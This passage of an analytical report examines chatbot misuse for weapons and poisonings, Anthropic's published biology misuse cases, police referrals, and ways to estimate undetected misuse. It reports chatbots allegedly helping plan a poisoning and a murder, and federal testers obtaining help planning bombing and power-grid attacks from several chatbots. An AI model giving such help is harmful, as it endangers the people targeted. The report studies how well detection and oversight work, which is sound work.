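Mediafax reports that users put similar questions to Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini. The Journal's sources could not tell whether the people asking were planning attacks or testing the chatbots. Google has also published a threat tracker, which Anthropic mentions, but it is about attempts to copy AI models.

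US federal law does not require an AI company to report users who ask how to make a weapon, so Anthropic had no federal duty to disclose any of the five cases. Representative Greg Casar objects that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in Common Dreams), and his objection applies to disclosure too.

### Police and court cases

No public criminal case appears to involve both a chatbot and a CBRN weapon in the usual sense. The closest is a domestic poisoning claim that a man brought against OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that his wife asked ChatGPT about a poisonous plant, presenting her questions as self-protection, and that it helped her plan to kill him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.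 OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

People also plot poisonings without AI. The leader of a white supremacist group received a 15-year prison sentence after pleading guilty to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin. He sent the ricin instructions to an undercover FBI agent, and The Jerusalem Post's *'Commander Butcher' sentenced to 15 years in prison* does not mention a chatbot.

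Chatbots do feature in investigations of conventional attacks:

- The FBI said the main suspect in the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had researched explosives with an AI program, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). Police had said the same of the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas that January.
- Indian investigators allege that a man accused over the Red Fort car bombing in Delhi, which killed 11 people, used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026).
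- A research network on extremism has counted at least five cases worldwide in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, as The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports.

So violent people do turn to chatbots for technical help. The lack of CBRN prosecutions is somewhat reassuring and fits the evidence that such weapons remain much harder to make than bombs, but it also depends on what companies tell the police. OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases of all kinds a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises another Journal story. If OpenAI banned hundreds of people who asked about poisons and weapons and referred none of them, few of those conversations could have led to a prosecution.

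Reporting users to law enforcement can work. A Florida man who had used ChatGPT to plan his former girlfriend's murder accepted a plea deal in August 2026, after OpenAI reported him to the FBI (CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*). OpenAI says it sends weapons questions to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. This rule is reasonable because most people who ask about poison will never hurt anyone, but it leaves the company to judge credibility from a conversation, without the background checks that the police could run.

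### What a company's own cases leave out

A company can report only the misuse it has noticed. Anthropic's publication includes no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models except one case of copying. This could mean that the models' stricter safeguards work, or that misusers escaped notice or chose models that were easier to misuse. Fable was also on sale for only the last part of the period the publication covers.

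Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and their solution would suit AI companies. They catch and mark some animals, make a second catch and see how many marked ones turn up again. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's classifier flags 20 dangerous projects, a separate review of accounts finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

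The company has found 30 different projects, so it has probably missed about 30 more. This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently. If both tend to detect the same careless users, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Anthropic could try this only if it recorded how it first found each case, and it has not published that information for all five. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as starting points for investigations.

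The biology chapter also does not give the total number of conversations flagged, accounts investigated, accounts banned or scientists cleared. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse, by contrast, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year, so readers know the size of the group behind its findings. Without the biology totals, readers cannot tell whether such research is becoming more common or Anthropic is getting better at finding it. They also cannot tell how many innocent scientists lost their accounts.

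Outside checking has been limited. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the publication before its release and found it alarming. Weber described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes beyond what Anthropic said it knew. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold names, countries and most technical details, but as a result other researchers cannot examine the projects.

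Public databases provide less independent confirmation than they appear to. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. It covers the same ChatGPT story as the newspapers, so counting it as a second source would mean counting the Journal's reporting twice.

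Covert testing could fill some of the gaps. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported in November 2026 that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plans involved a bombing and the electrical grid, not CBRN weapons. Testers know exactly how many attempts they made, whereas a company doesn't know how many of its users attempt misuse. By asking each company which of their accounts it had flagged, testers could work out the share of misuse it detects.

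### Are the cases evidence of danger?

Sceptics doubt that such cases matter much. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. The biologist who criticised Anthropic in Cremieux in June 2026 argued that restrictions should be based on empirical data rather than an imagined catastrophe. The essay also argued that regulation would delay access to advanced capabilities by less than a year, because capable Chinese models exist.

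Anthropic's five cases partly answer the first complaint, because they involve real scientists, real institutions and planned or active laboratory work. They don't show that Claude made any pathogen more dangerous. In the bird flu case, Anthropic thought Claude's help was minor. The chikungunya researchers' use of a rival model supports the sceptics' point about alternatives, at least until other developers adopt similar filters.

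A second group of critics doubts the company's motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for a cybersecurity model and that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image (AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*). The biology chapter, which she was not discussing, also lacks false-positive rates. Anthropic also sells the vetted access that it recommends. However, the chapter includes facts unflattering to the company, such as the operator's return and the hour in which Opus 5 drafted a grant application for someone who should not have had access.

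Anthropic has applied a stricter standard to others' evidence than to its own. When the New York Times published transcripts in April 2026 in which chatbots discussed biological attacks, Alex Sanderford, who oversees trust and safety policy at Anthropic, objected that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act, according to Futurism. That test is fair, and Anthropic's own cases should have to meet it too.

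The best reply to the sceptics is that a company cannot wait for proof of harm when a single missed case could kill thousands. This justifies investigating doubtful work and temporarily blocking it, but it does not show how much help Claude gave. Independent biologists could assess that without knowing why the scientists were asking, by reading the conversations in confidence and comparing the help with what the scientists could have got from colleagues, published papers or an open-weight model.
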